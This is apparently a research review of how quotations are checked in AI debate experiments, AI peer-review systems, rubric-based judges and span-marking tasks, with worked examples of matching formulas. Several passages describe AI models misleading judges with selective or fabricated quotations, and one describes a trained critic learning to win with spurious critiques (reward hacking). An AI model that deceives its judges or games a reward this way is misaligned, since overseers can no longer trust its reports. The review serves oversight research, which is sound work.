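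There is less evidence about how people used the labels. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during Khan and colleagues' project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations when deciding. The survey doesn't show how well they would have judged with unlabelled quotations.

People can also benefit from debate when there is no text to quote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about little-known technologies, without giving the debaters a source that the judge couldn't see. People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy did not help them. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Debate can therefore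 help people without verified quotations, but such quotations probably contribute a lot to the much higher accuracy on QuALITY.

### Genuine quotations that mislead

The check accepts any continuous stretch of the story, whatever the debater says about it. One of Khan and colleagues' sample debates concerns a girl called Teena, who hikes with her neighbour Eddie. The debater arguing for the wrong answer claimed that Eddie taught her about isotopes during the hike, and quoted his explanation. Eddie gives that explanation at dinner, after the hike. The other debater pointed this out and quoted a request for Eddie to explain "what a radioisotope is". The judge picked the right answer with 85% confidence.

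This is how debate is supposed to deal with selective quotation, with an opponent who has read the story supplying the missing context. The quotation didn't settle the matter by itself, because it shows that somebody asked Eddie a question but not where they were. It probably helped that the debater with the wrong answer did not really dispute the dinner in the last round.

Software could also have helped here. A search that finds a quotation also finds its position, and Michael and colleagues' interface listed quotations in the order they appear in the story. Such a list would have placed Eddie's explanation after his suggestion that they eat their sandwiches and go home.

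Another sample debate, about what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier, went wrong. The narrator asks Paul what brings him to Earth, and Paul replies that he is doing research for a "meat trust". Paul then asks the narrator the same question, and the narrator answers, "Scouting the place for thrill tourists." One debater quoted the line about scouting and attributed it to Paul. The other correctly objected, but kept repeating the line about the meat trust. Starting that quotation a few words earlier, to include "I asked him", would have shown that the narrator was asking and Paul was answering.

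The judge leaned towards the wrong answer, with 55% confidence, partly because the scouting speech was "already fully highlighted as a quote". The highlight showed only that the words were in the story, but the judge took it as evidence that the debater was right about who said them. A label such as "found in the story" might be safer than "verified", which a judge could take to cover the debater's claim as well.

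Khan and colleagues found that the most common problem in debates that judges got wrong was that the debater with the right answer chose quotations poorly, which happened in 67% of them. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all. Opponents can correct a misleading quotation only if they find the right passage, have room to quote it, and are arguing a point that a short passage can show.

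A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has to ask for whatever is missing. In one consultancy, the question was why nobody in a small town knows a man called Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star, but the consultant had to argue that he was using a false name. It quoted townspeople who had never heard of him and left out a line about "visiting every habitable star system". The judge asked twice for more evidence but still ended up leaning towards the wrong answer. A failure to extract key evidence contributed to 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, and to 52% in Michael and colleagues' study. In the latter study, dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time.

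Good questions from the judge can sometimes make up for the missing opponent. In another consultancy, the consultant claimed that a senator had "chewed out" a man called Conners, citing a real line about a senator's secretary. The judge, who had never read the story, did a support check by pointing out that the line did not show any contact between Conners and the senator and asking for one that did. The consultant could offer only inference, so the judge rejected the claim.

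The check is stricter about cuts in the middle of a quotation than about cuts at the ends. Khan and colleagues' software shortened arguments that exceeded the word limit. If the cut fell inside a quotation, the software closed the tags so that the remaining part could still be checked. Leaving words out of the middle makes the search fail, even when the omission is fair. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, an article describes the common bile duct and explains in the next sentence which two ducts join to form it. A debater shortened this to "The common bile duct... is formed by the union of" the two, and the quotation was labelled unverified. The shortened version was accurate, although the debater used it to argue, wrongly, that one of the two ducts was the same as the common bile duct.

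Stripping punctuation would not have made that passage match, because the article has other words between the two parts. A checker could split a quotation at each ellipsis and search for the parts in order, but then a debater could replace a "not" with an ellipsis and still have the quotation verified.

Like a consultant, a single critic has no opponent, but the rater of a critique can usually read the text and look for missing context. Some recent debate designs are closer to this. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer along with the critic's argument. Access to the text presumably protects less against selective quotation when the text is long, since few raters will read a whole repository to check one line.

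Training can make the problem worse, because a critic rewarded for persuading a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* finds that debate kept the judge accurate during training, but it also describes a related mathematics experiment in which the critic learned to win with spurious critiques.

### Whether people notice false quotations

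These experiments do not show how well people detect false quotations without help. Khan and colleagues' human judges could not read the story, and their interface highlighted any quotation that failed the check. Michael and colleagues' judges also knew which quotations were verbatim. The experiment with changed labels used only model judges and left the quotations unchanged. It measured whether a model follows a warning, not whether it can detect a problem without one.

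In the error analysis, unverified quotations from the side with the right answer contributed to none of the wrong debate judgements and 3% of the wrong consultancy judgements. This evidence is limited because Khan and colleagues had no separate category for judges who believed a false quotation from the other side.

A direct test would give raters a text and a critique of it in which some quotations have been altered. Half of the raters would also see labels showing whether an existence check had found each quotation in the text. The alterations should range from a changed comma to an invented sentence, because a rater who skims may catch only the most obvious ones. Comparing how many altered quotations each group caught, and how long they took, would show what the labels add to a rater's own reading.

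## AI review of scientific papers: fuzzy matching of quotations

Software that reviews a scientific paper usually starts from a PDF. The extracted text can contain split words, broken equations and stray spaces, and a model may correct these errors when it quotes a passage. Normalised matching, as in the debate experiments, allows for only some of these changes, so some systems use fuzzy matching instead.

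### A finding that depends on its quotation

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether a paper's contributions are new and supports its verdicts with quotations. The team has published the system's reports on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, first lists up to three contributions that the authors claim, such as a new method or dataset. An academic search engine then supplies up to ten earlier papers for each contribution. The model compares the new paper with one earlier paper at a time, with the text of both in its input. For each contribution, it decides whether the earlier paper can refute the claim to novelty, or marks the relationship as unclear.

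If the model answers "can refute", it must supply pairs of quotations, one from each paper, and explain how each pair supports the verdict. A quotation can be up to 90 words long, and the prompt requires the model to copy it "character-by-character, including punctuation and spacing". Software then searches the two papers for the quotations, and the final report includes only those it finds. If a "can refute" verdict has no verified evidence, the software changes it to "cannot refute".

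If the model correctly notices that an earlier paper already described the method but garbles the quotations, the verdict becomes "cannot refute", the same as for an unrelated paper. Zhang and colleagues accept losing some true findings this way because they consider a false refutation more harmful to authors than a missed one. This rule seems reasonable for a charge this serious, but it makes the existence check much more powerful than in the debate experiments, where an argument with a failed quotation stayed in the transcript with a warning label. It also gives the designers a good reason to match quotations loosely.

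Zhang and colleagues leave the support check to users, telling them to compare every refutation with the sources by hand. Two papers can both contain the words "a unified reinforcement learning framework" and describe quite different software.

The prompt for the first step shows why some tolerance is necessary. It requires the model to copy each of the authors' claims verbatim, in at most 40 words, but without double quotation marks, which could break the output format. If the authors put a term in double quotation marks, the model can't follow both instructions, and an exact match would reject a copy that differs only in those marks. The paper describes an existence check only for the evidence quotations and for passages of suspected text reuse, not for these copied claims.

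### How OpenNovelty matches a quotation

The appendix gives the matching procedure, which compares tokens instead of characters. Tokens here are roughly words, not the word fragments a language model generates.

1. The software splits the quotation and the paper into tokens at spaces and punctuation. It converts them to lower case and strips punctuation from their ends.
2. It looks for pieces of the quotation, called anchors, in the paper. Each anchor is at least 20 characters long, and the search uses Python's SequenceMatcher.
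3. An anchor counts as a hit if at least 60% of its tokens match.
4. The software calculates c, the average share of matching tokens among the hits, and h, the hit ratio, which is the share of anchors that are hits.
5. It checks whether the hits are close together in the paper, with no more than 300 tokens between one and the next. If so, they are "compact".
6. It calculates a confidence score and accepts the quotation if the score exceeds 0.6.

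The formula for the score is:

confidence = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × h, if the hits are compact

confidence = 0.5 × (0.7 × c + 0.3 × h), if they are not

Suppose a quotation has three anchors of 12 tokens each. The first matches completely, the second matches in 10 tokens, and the model invented the third. Then c is about 0.92, the average of 1 and 0.83, and h is 2/3. If the two hits are close together, the confidence is 0.64 + 0.20 = 0.84, and the software accepts the quotation although a third of it is invented. If the hits are more than 300 tokens apart, the score halves to 0.42 and the quotation fails. Every quotation with hits this scattered fails, because its score can't exceed 0.5.

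The 300-token limit allows omissions. In one of the debate experiments, a fair quotation failed the check because the debater had replaced some words about the bile duct with an ellipsis. OpenNovelty's matcher would probably accept that quotation, but it would also accept a misleading sentence that the model had made by joining two half-sentences from neighbouring paragraphs.

For a short quotation with a single anchor, the 0.6 threshold makes no difference. If the anchor is a hit, h is 1 and c is at least 0.6, so the confidence is at least 0.72, even when two out of every five tokens are wrong.

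The formula, at least as printed, has a bigger problem with long quotations. Because c averages only the hits, a single perfect anchor contributes 0.7 however many others miss. If nine of ten anchors are invented and the tenth matches perfectly, the confidence is 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73, which passes. The matching anchor could be a stock phrase such as "in this paper we propose", which is long enough at 24 characters.

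The appendix doesn't describe how the software divides a quotation into anchors, and the program may have safeguards that the formula leaves out. For suspected text reuse, the rules also require each passage to be at least 30 words long and at least 60% of its tokens to match its source. Applying the same 60% rule to refutation evidence would reject a quotation that is nine-tenths invented.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how many quotations failed the check or how many verdicts the software changed as a result. They plan to compare the "can refute" verdicts with expert assessments, but had not done so when they published the system.

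### Edit distance and the missing "not"

A stricter similarity threshold would reject most invented quotations, but it would not reliably separate harmless copying errors from harmful ones. Edit distance, a common measure of similarity, counts character changes regardless of their effect on meaning. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

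Suppose a paper contains the sentence "The loop does not terminate when n is zero", and a critique quotes it without the "not". The model has deleted three letters and a space, so the distance is 4. The original has 42 characters, which makes the similarity 1 − 4/42, or about 0.90.

The other case comes from research on marking spans of text. The source has "Saint - Gaudens", with a space on each side of the hyphen, and the model copies it as "Saint-Gaudens". The distance is 2 and the longer string has 15 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/15, or about 0.87.

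| Source | Copy | Edits | Similarity | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop does not terminate when n is zero | The loop does terminate when n is zero | 4 in 42 | 0.90 | No |
| Saint - Gaudens | Saint-Gaudens | 2 in 15 | 0.87 | Yes |

A threshold of 0.85 accepts both the sentence with the reversed meaning and the correct name, while a threshold of 0.95 rejects both. A threshold of 0.88 is worse than either, since it accepts the sentence and rejects the name. No threshold accepts the name and rejects the sentence, because the sentence scores higher. The invented line `return [0] * n` also scored higher than a harmless miscopy under SequenceMatcher's ratio, so the problem isn't limited to one formula.

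This problem is worse in longer quotations. If the missing "not" comes from a quotation of 420 characters, the similarity rises to 0.99. Small, damaging changes are therefore most likely to pass a fixed threshold in long quotations, which raters are least likely to compare word by word.

OpenNovelty splits text at punctuation and removes it, so both versions of the name become "saint" and "gaudens", and the hyphen would not lower the score of a longer quotation. But the matcher would also accept the sentence without "not", because all eight tokens of the copy occur in the source in the same order. Even if only the longest unbroken run counts, "terminate when n is zero" is five of the eight tokens, or 63%, and the confidence is 0.74.

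Even with the spacing out of the way, a strict threshold on tokens would reject some accurate quotations. Leaving out "not" is one edit in nine tokens, a similarity of 0.89, so a threshold of 0.95 would catch it. But if the PDF breaks "terminate" at the end of a line, the extracted text has "termi-" and "nate" as separate tokens. A model that writes the whole word then makes two edits in ten tokens, a similarity of 0.80, so the harmless change again scores lower than the missing "not". The designer could add a rule for broken words, and then another for the next kind of damage, but each rule only covers damage that somebody thought of.

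Software could also flag any difference that involves a negation or a number. This would catch the missing "not", but some harmful changes involve neither. Lin and colleagues' HalluPeer paper gives an example from a real conference review. The paper under review described "an optimistic strategy akin to the maximax strategy", and the reviewer quoted it with "minimax" instead. The reviewer then complained that the sentence contradicted the next one, which was about a conservative strategy similar to minimax.

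Turning "maximax" into "minimax" takes two edits. The reviewer also left out the citation marker "[6]" and the space before it, which takes four more. The clause has 100 characters in the paper, so the harmful substitution alone gives a similarity of 0.98, higher than the 0.96 for the harmless omission alone.

This reviewer may have copied correctly. Authors often revise a paper after review, and Lin and colleagues do not say which version they compared with this quotation. If the submitted version had "minimax" and the authors later corrected it, the complaint was justified. An existence check has to search the version the reviewer read. For this reason, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) retrieved the blind submission of each paper for *Sem-Detect*, a study of how to recognise AI-written reviews.

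### Finding the passage and showing its own words

A safer design uses the similarity score only to find a passage. The software looks for the part of the source most similar to the model's quotation and replaces the quotation with the source's exact words.

Suppose a critique misquotes "The loop does not terminate when n is zero" as "The loop does terminate when n is zero" and objects that this can't be right. Once the software substitutes the original wording, the rater sees "does not terminate" beside the comment and can tell that the objection is mistaken. The substitution also restores any misspelling that the model corrected while copying.

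Some threshold is still necessary, because even an invented quotation has a most similar passage in the paper. Without a minimum score, the software would replace the invented quotation with a genuine but irrelevant one, which may be harder to spot. But the threshold can be fairly low, since it only has to reject quotations with no counterpart in the paper. "Saint-Gaudens" and the sentence without "not" can both pass, and the rater will see the correct wording in each case.

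Silently replacing the model's quotation with the source's words would be a mistake. The comment is still based on the model's version of the passage, and a "not" missing from that version strongly suggests that the comment is wrong. Showing the source's words with the differences marked would keep that evidence visible.

The best evidence for searching first and checking afterwards comes from a different task. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) wanted to insert recorded speeches from the US Congress into an automated podcast. A model picked quotations from the official record, and software then had to find where each one was spoken in the recording. The official record is lightly edited and the transcript of the recording comes from speech recognition, so the wording often differs slightly, such as "U.S." in one and "United States" in the other.

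In the basic set-up, a model received the quotation and the whole transcript, about 2,800 sentences, and returned the start and end times of the passage. In the assisted set-up, the fuzzy-matching library RapidFuzz first narrowed the transcript to a short snippet, and the model searched only that. McCammon tested both set-ups with six models from the Gemini and GPT-5 families. The assisted set-up raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points, with the largest gains for the weaker models. It also cut the average time from 16.1 to 8.1 seconds and the average cost per correct answer from about 5.5 cents to less than half a cent.

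Most of the benefit probably comes from giving the model less to read, since the snippet left out about 99% of the sentences. Even the weak models were nearly always right when McCammon gave them snippets that contained the quotation verbatim. But for verbatim quotations, McCammon recommends using an ordinary string search, which is cheaper and faster than a language model.

When a quotation was absent, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reported this in 95% to 100% of test cases, so this kind of search doesn't have to return a passage every time. A common error was to start or end the passage one sentence too early or too late, which happened in about 5% of cases with the best prompt layout and 12% to 16% with a poorer one. In a critique, this error could put the highlight next to the fault instead of on it.

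The experiment measured only whether the model found the right place. McCammon altered the quotations artificially. A model that matched "does terminate" to "does not terminate" would have received full marks. The second model could also be used to judge whether the differences change the meaning, since it is given both versions, but that would need a separate test.

### What other AI reviewers check

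AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every paper in the full review stage of its 2026 main track one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, which covered topics such as the correctness of the mathematics and the quality of the experiments, and then drafted a review. It then checked the draft against the paper, flagged unsupported claims and factual problems, and wrote the final version.

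After that, a second model, o4-mini, checked the finished reviews for offensive language, possible bias, missing sections and anything that revealed the authors' identities, and people then inspected the reviews it flagged. These checks don't require the paper, and o4-mini didn't have it, so it couldn't tell whether a quoted sentence existed. Only the rereading stage could have caught a false quotation, and it relied on the same model that wrote the draft. Biswas and colleagues don't describe a string search for quotations, which would have taken very little computation by comparison.

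Such a search would have to cover both versions of each paper that the reviewing model received, because a quotation might match only one. The model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so the researchers added a version made by text-recognition software.

The researchers used a GPTZero tool to check all 1,356 citations to other work in 100 randomly chosen reviews. The tool marked eight citations as "unsure" and two as "fake". The researchers checked these ten by hand and found that all the cited works existed, though one citation named the wrong venue. This is a very good result for the citations, but the check didn't measure how accurately the reviews quoted or described the paper under review.

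Respondents to the conference's survey rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones, on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews somewhat more likely to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points. Factual errors and misreadings were among the five most common pilot-specific complaints in the written comments.

The same researchers did use an existence check to build a benchmark for their system. A model proposed edits that would introduce errors into published papers, and had to quote the original text of each passage with its file name and line numbers. The software accepted an edit only if the quotation matched the file at those lines and the edited paper still compiled. These checks ensured that each edit could be made, but not that it introduced a serious error. Two people independently inspected 35 of the edits and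 agreed that 22 introduced errors a reviewer should mention.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to OpenNovelty. A model lists every specific factual claim in an AI review, including quoted phrases, and looks for each in the paper. A claim counts against the review only if the paper contradicts it. Claims the model can't find carry no penalty, because they may come from a table or figure lost in the conversion to text.

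This is sensible for a number that could come from a table, but too lenient for a quotation. The paper will rarely contradict the claim that it contains a certain phrase, so a reviewer could invent the phrase without penalty. It would be better to separate the two kinds of claim and run a string search on the quotations. If the search fails, a person could check the original PDF in case the conversion lost the passage.

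Experts have found false quotations in AI reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The study lists five cases under the heading of misquoted or fabricated quotations. In one, Gemini 3.0 misquoted a paper and then called the misquoted claim incorrect. In another, GPT-5.2 used the term "CuTe", which an expert could not find in the paper or its supplement. A string search would probably have caught both errors.

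A third case in the list differs because Gemini 3.0 compared sentences that came from separate parts of a manuscript and described separate parts of a process. If it copied the sentences correctly, they were misattached quotations. The list also depends on what the experts noticed, so it may leave out less obvious misquotations.

### False statements in reviews

For the HalluPeer benchmark, Lin and colleagues collected 12,000 papers and about 38,000 human-written reviews from two machine-learning conferences. A language model then made individual review sentences false, for example by changing a number, swapping a method's name or exaggerating a result. A detector has to find the altered sentences using the reviewed paper.

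Existing tools for checking text against a source did little better than chance at identifying reviews that contained an altered sentence. On single sentences, GPT-5.2 found 73% of the false ones, and 70% of the sentences it flagged were false. Qwen3-32B, an open model that the researchers trained on the task, found 89%, and 94% of the sentences it flagged were false. It had an advantage because its training used the same kind of artificial error as the test.

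Real errors are much rarer. Two experts read 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS 2024 against the papers and found 20 false statements, about 1.7 per hundred reviews. A version of Qwen3-32B trained only on artificial errors from the other conference flagged 272 of these reviews, including all 20 with a real error. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, flagged only 20 reviews and was right about 17. The trained model would suit a first pass that must not miss any errors, if someone has time to check the 252 false alarms.

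Some false alarms came from accurate quotations. When a reviewer quotes a paper's exaggerated claim to criticise it, the detector flags the reviewer for making a claim that the paper's evidence doesn't support. An existence check could help, because if the flagged words are a quotation and the software finds them in the paper, the claim is the authors'. If the reviewer paraphrases the claim instead, somebody still has to read the paper to find out who exaggerated.

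## Scoring by rubric: judges that must quote evidence

Besides writing reviews, language models score texts against a rubric (a written description of what each score means) or pick the better of two answers. Researchers can compare these judgements with human ones to measure whether quoting evidence improves a judgement or only makes it easier to audit. So far, asking for evidence has left accuracy almost unchanged, checking the quotations has improved it slightly, and making the judge decide from the extracted evidence alone has reduced it.

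### Evidence rules for each kind of item

*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a rubric into a fixed checklist before scoring begins. A model may interpret a phrase such as "adequate mastery" differently each time, so the system has a model interpret the rubric once and reuses the result. For school essays, the checklist has 20 items covering position, evidence, organisation and language.

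Software splits each essay into numbered sentences and paragraphs. The judge rates every item 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear) and cites evidence by number. The evidence rule depends on the type of item:

| Type | Example | What the judge supplies | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local quote | States a clear position | A sentence number and a quotation | The quotation is in that sentence |
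| Span level | Orders reasons in a coherent progression | A passage from a paragraph, with a supporting quotation | The passage is in that paragraph |
| Global diagnostic | Maintains a focused flow | A short assessment with supporting quotations | Each quotation is in the unit cited for it |
| Weakly groundable | Is readable enough for the task | A rating with lower confidence, or a request for human review | No quotation to check |

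Sentence numbers make the check stricter than a search of the whole essay, because a genuine quotation fails if the judge cites the wrong sentence. They also usually show which occurrence of a repeated phrase the judge means.

In Hong and colleagues' worked example, a student urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, who cross the oceans to help people after the Second World War. The judge quotes "I think that you should defineatly join the Saegoing Cowboys" as evidence of a clear position, and "oppurtunity of a lifetime" for the item on spelling and grammar. Both quotations keep the student's misspellings.

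The software counted all eight pieces of evidence for this essay as valid, although one appears to be the readability item, which has no quotation. Hong and colleagues give no pass rate for the thousands of other essays they scored.

The software does not check whether a quotation supports the judge's decision. For the item on the order of the reasons, the judge quotes the sentence that introduces "a few different reasons". The sentence is in the essay, but it shows neither the reasons nor their order. No short quotation could show the order, because it depends on the whole essay. The judge also can't quote material that is missing from an essay. On average, 14 of the 20 items concern a paragraph or the whole essay, so for most items a quotation can only illustrate the judge's decision.

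The evidence rules also depend on how the model interprets the rubric. When Hong and colleagues had a model turn a rubric for summaries into a checklist three times, the number of local-quote items averaged 11.7 with a standard deviation of 7.2. Fixing the checklist ensures that every text is judged by the same rules, but a different run might have produced quite different ones.

### How much the quotation check adds

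The score for each trait, such as organisation, starts from the average rating of its checklist items. On a scale from 1 to 6, the formula is

score = 1 + 5 × (average rating / 2), rounded to a whole number.

If a trait has five items rated 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, the average is 1.6 and the score is 5. The paper also describes a penalty for missing evidence, which caps the score if too few of the trait's quotations pass the check. With a cap of 3, this trait would drop from 5 to 3. OpenNovelty instead withdraws a verdict whose quotations fail.

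The worked example requires exactly two quotations per trait, which leaves no spare if one fails. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that strict matching can reject valid evidence and make scores too low. This would probably affect poor spellers most, because a judge that corrects their spelling while copying produces a quotation that doesn't match the original text.

The last step is calibration. A regression combines the trait scores with other information, and the software then adjusts the results so that they are distributed much like human scores on a sample of marked texts. The average trait score for the Seagoing Cowboys essay was 3.5. Calibration raised it to 4, the same score the human grader gave.

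Hong and colleagues measure agreement with human graders by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They removed one part of the system at a time, with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as the judge:

| Version | School essays | Summaries | English learners' essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.728 | 0.337 | 0.521 |
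| Without the quotation check and its penalty | 0.690 | 0.328 | 0.470 |
| Without the fixed checklist | 0.699 | 0.314 | 0.481 |
| Without calibration | 0.264 | 0.281 | 0.356 |

Removing the quotation check lowered the agreement score by 0.04 on school essays, 0.01 on summaries and 0.05 on learners' essays. The drop on summaries is well within sampling error, since the standard error for that dataset is about 0.03. The drops on the two sets of essays are more likely to be real.

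This comparison removes the check and the penalty together, and the judge presumably still had to supply quotations. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of having to quote. The gain on essays does suggest that a fair number of quotations failed the check, because the penalty applies only when one fails.

Calibration had a much larger effect, but mostly because it corrects the scale. A judge could rank the essays as human graders do and still get a low kappa by scoring each one a point too harshly. Without calibration, RULERS did worse on school essays than direct scoring, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one score. In a separate comparison, direct scoring reached a kappa of about 0.46 without calibration.

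When Hong and colleagues calibrated every method on 200 marked texts, RULERS still did better. It scored 0.708 on school essays, against 0.541 for direct scoring, and 0.529 on learners' essays, against 0.345. Its lead on summaries was much smaller, at 0.398 against 0.366. With only 50 marked summaries for calibration, direct scoring did better, at 0.362 against 0.281.

Calibration alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage on essays, but the quotations may not explain it either. For RULERS, the regression receives the separate trait scores, the judge's confidence and the essay's length, while for the other methods it receives only the final score. People tend to give longer essays higher marks, so length alone could explain part of the gap. The small losses from removing the quotation check are better evidence of what checking contributes.

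RULERS also used about 4,800 tokens per school essay, compared with 1,400 for direct scoring. The audit trail may justify some of the extra tokens even where accuracy hardly changes, because a teacher can look up sentence 28 and see the misspelling.

### Deciding from the evidence alone

In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested what happens when a judge has to rely on its own notes. The experiment used 1,500 pairs of answers from three datasets, with a human preference recorded for each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each judged every pair by four methods and in both orders, for a total of 24,000 judgements.

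In standard judging, the model reads the question and both answers, explains its reasoning and picks a winner, all in one call (a single request to the model). Structured judging also takes one call, but the prompt asks for criteria and "exact evidence from both answers" before the verdict. In the evidence lock, the first call extracts evidence without picking a winner, and the second call picks one using only that evidence. In the pointwise lock, two calls assess the answers separately and a third compares the assessments.

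| Method | What the final call receives | Agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Question and both answers | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Structured | Question and both answers | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Evidence lock | Extracted evidence only | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Pointwise lock | Two separate assessments only | 67.3% | 69.2% |

The first two rows most directly test whether asking for evidence improves judgement. The differences are 0.7 points in one direction and 0.2 in the other, both compatible with no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 46% more tokens under structured judging, with no clear gain in accuracy. The set-up didn't check whether the "exact evidence" was exact, so these results test only the effect of asking for evidence, not of verifying it.

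Compared with structured judging, the evidence lock reduced agreement by 4.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6 for GPT-5. It also made the judges less consistent. Swapping the order of the answers changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdict in 18.9% of pairs, up from 10.9% under standard judging, and GPT-5's in 15.9%, up from 8.3%.

Singh's explanation is that a written record can leave out distinctions, flatten trade-offs or keep a slant that came from the order of the answers, and a judge that can't see the answers can't correct these faults. A secondary analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations, labelled by a model, is consistent with this. The explanations mentioned the criterion that had decided the matter for people in 73.4% of standard judgements, but in only 65.2% under the evidence lock. The rate of unsupported claims stayed at about 2%.

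Singh acknowledges that the experiment does not prove this explanation, because the evidence lock also adds a second call and separates extraction from decision. Testing a version that gives the second call both the record and the original answers would help isolate the cause.

These results are compatible with those for RULERS. The RULERS judge has the whole essay in its input while it rates the checklist, and the software checks the quotations afterwards, so a judge that quotes a poor example can still take the rest of the essay into account. The evidence lock removes the rest of the essay from the judge's input, and even a perfect check that the quotations in the record exist would not restore what the first call left out.

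Extracting evidence in a separate step can work if the scorer can still see the full answer. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) use two model calls in *AutoSCORE*. The first picks out the parts of a student's answer that matter to the rubric, and the second assigns the score from those parts and the full answer. They report better agreement with human graders than with a single call, although they did not verify the extracted text. Hong and colleagues describe AutoSCORE as scoring without the full text, so the low results they report for it may not apply to the original design.

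*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) also found that the source text shown to a judge determined which errors it detected. Asking the judge to restate the material before judging made it perform worse.

### Real evidence, wrong verdict

A judge given the right evidence may still not follow it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested judges on 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The judges could answer "conflicting", and the prompt explained when to do so and gave three examples. Four models still chose one side for 21% to 48% of the claims.

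One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. When Xu asked two models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence conflicted, they recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier ignored it. Accurate quotations from both sides would have made the mistake easy for a person to spot, but the judge could have supplied them and still given the same verdict.

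Software could instead use failed quotations as a warning that a verdict is unreliable. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) uses the reasoning a judge has already written to estimate how far to trust the judge. One measure searches the source for each passage in quotation marks, using fuzzy matching with a threshold of 80% token overlap. It then calculates the share found, giving longer passages more weight. Other measures include whether the reasoning steps agree with the verdict, how evenly the findings are split, and how often the judge uses words such as "however".

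The quotation measure seems to add little to the others. Qi and colleagues report how well each set of measures separates right verdicts from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With all seven measures, the scores were 0.642 for judgements of summaries and 0.750 for a fact-checking dataset. Without the quotation measure and the measure of how evenly the findings are split, they were 0.645 and 0.751.

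This may be because many wrong verdicts come from misreading real evidence. On the fact-checking dataset, 59% of errors had reasoning that largely agreed with the verdict. A judge can also get a lower quotation score for correctly finding that something is missing. In one made-up example, a judge checks three claims about a job applicant against a résumé. It quotes the résumé for two and correctly reports that the résumé does not support the third, about leading a team of twelve. Its quotation score is two thirds, apparently because there was nothing to quote for the third claim.

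### Charges that a judge takes back

A critique can also fail when the judge quotes correctly but the software reads only part of the judge's output. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that detects hallucinations from a model's internal activity. For training data, they had Qwen2.5-32B compare other models' answers with their sources and list every unsupported or contradicted span. Software then located each span in the answer by exact match and labelled it as hallucinated.

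Sometimes the judge listed a span as a hallucination, then contradicted itself in the explanation that followed. For a summary of an article about *Rolling Stone*, it listed "The magazine issued an apology" and then wrote that the source supported the statement, "so it is not a hallucination". The software read only the list, so the span was still labeled a hallucination. Bar-Shalom and colleagues estimate that this happened to 49 of 2,967 flagged spans, or 1.7%.

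An existence check can't catch this error, and a support check might miss it too if it looks only at the list, because the judge withdraws the criticism in the explanation. The simplest remedy is to ask for the explanation first and the list last, so that the list reflects any corrections made in the explanation. The prompt could also require a final decision beside each span, and the software could drop any span the judge marks as not faulty. Banning the explanation would remove the contradiction but leave the false criticism in the list, where it would be harder for a person to detect.

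Withdrawn charges were a small part of the problem. In a manual audit of 220 flagged spans, the most common error was a false charge that the judge did not withdraw. For example, the judge flagged "located in Santa Barbara, CA" in a restaurant description, although the source gave the city as Santa Barbara. All 220 spans matched the answers exactly, but the software had already discarded any it could not find.

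## Marking spans: how often copied text cannot be found

Bar-Shalom and colleagues' audit covered only spans that the software had found, so it can't measure how often the judge miscopied. Other researchers have counted such failures in models that had to mark or quote parts of a text in their context, such as the names in a news story or the errors in a translation. From none to three quarters of a model's quotations failed the existence check, depending on the model, the instruction and the matching rule.

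### Tags, positions and copies

Semin and colleagues group the ways of marking a span into three types. In tagging, the model retypes the whole text and puts tags around the spans. In indexing, it gives the character positions where each span starts and ends. In matching, it copies only the span, and software searches the text for the copy. CriticGPT and most of the other critics described so far use a form of matching.

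The table shows how a model could mark the faulty expression in `n_lists`, the two-line function with the shared list. The last column gives the output length in characters for Semin and colleagues' formats, where t is the length of the text, m is the number of spans and s is their average length.

| Method | What the model writes | Output length |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | The whole function, ending in `return <entity type="BUG">[[]] * n</entity>` | t + 28m |
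| Indexing | `[27:35] = BUG` | 17m |
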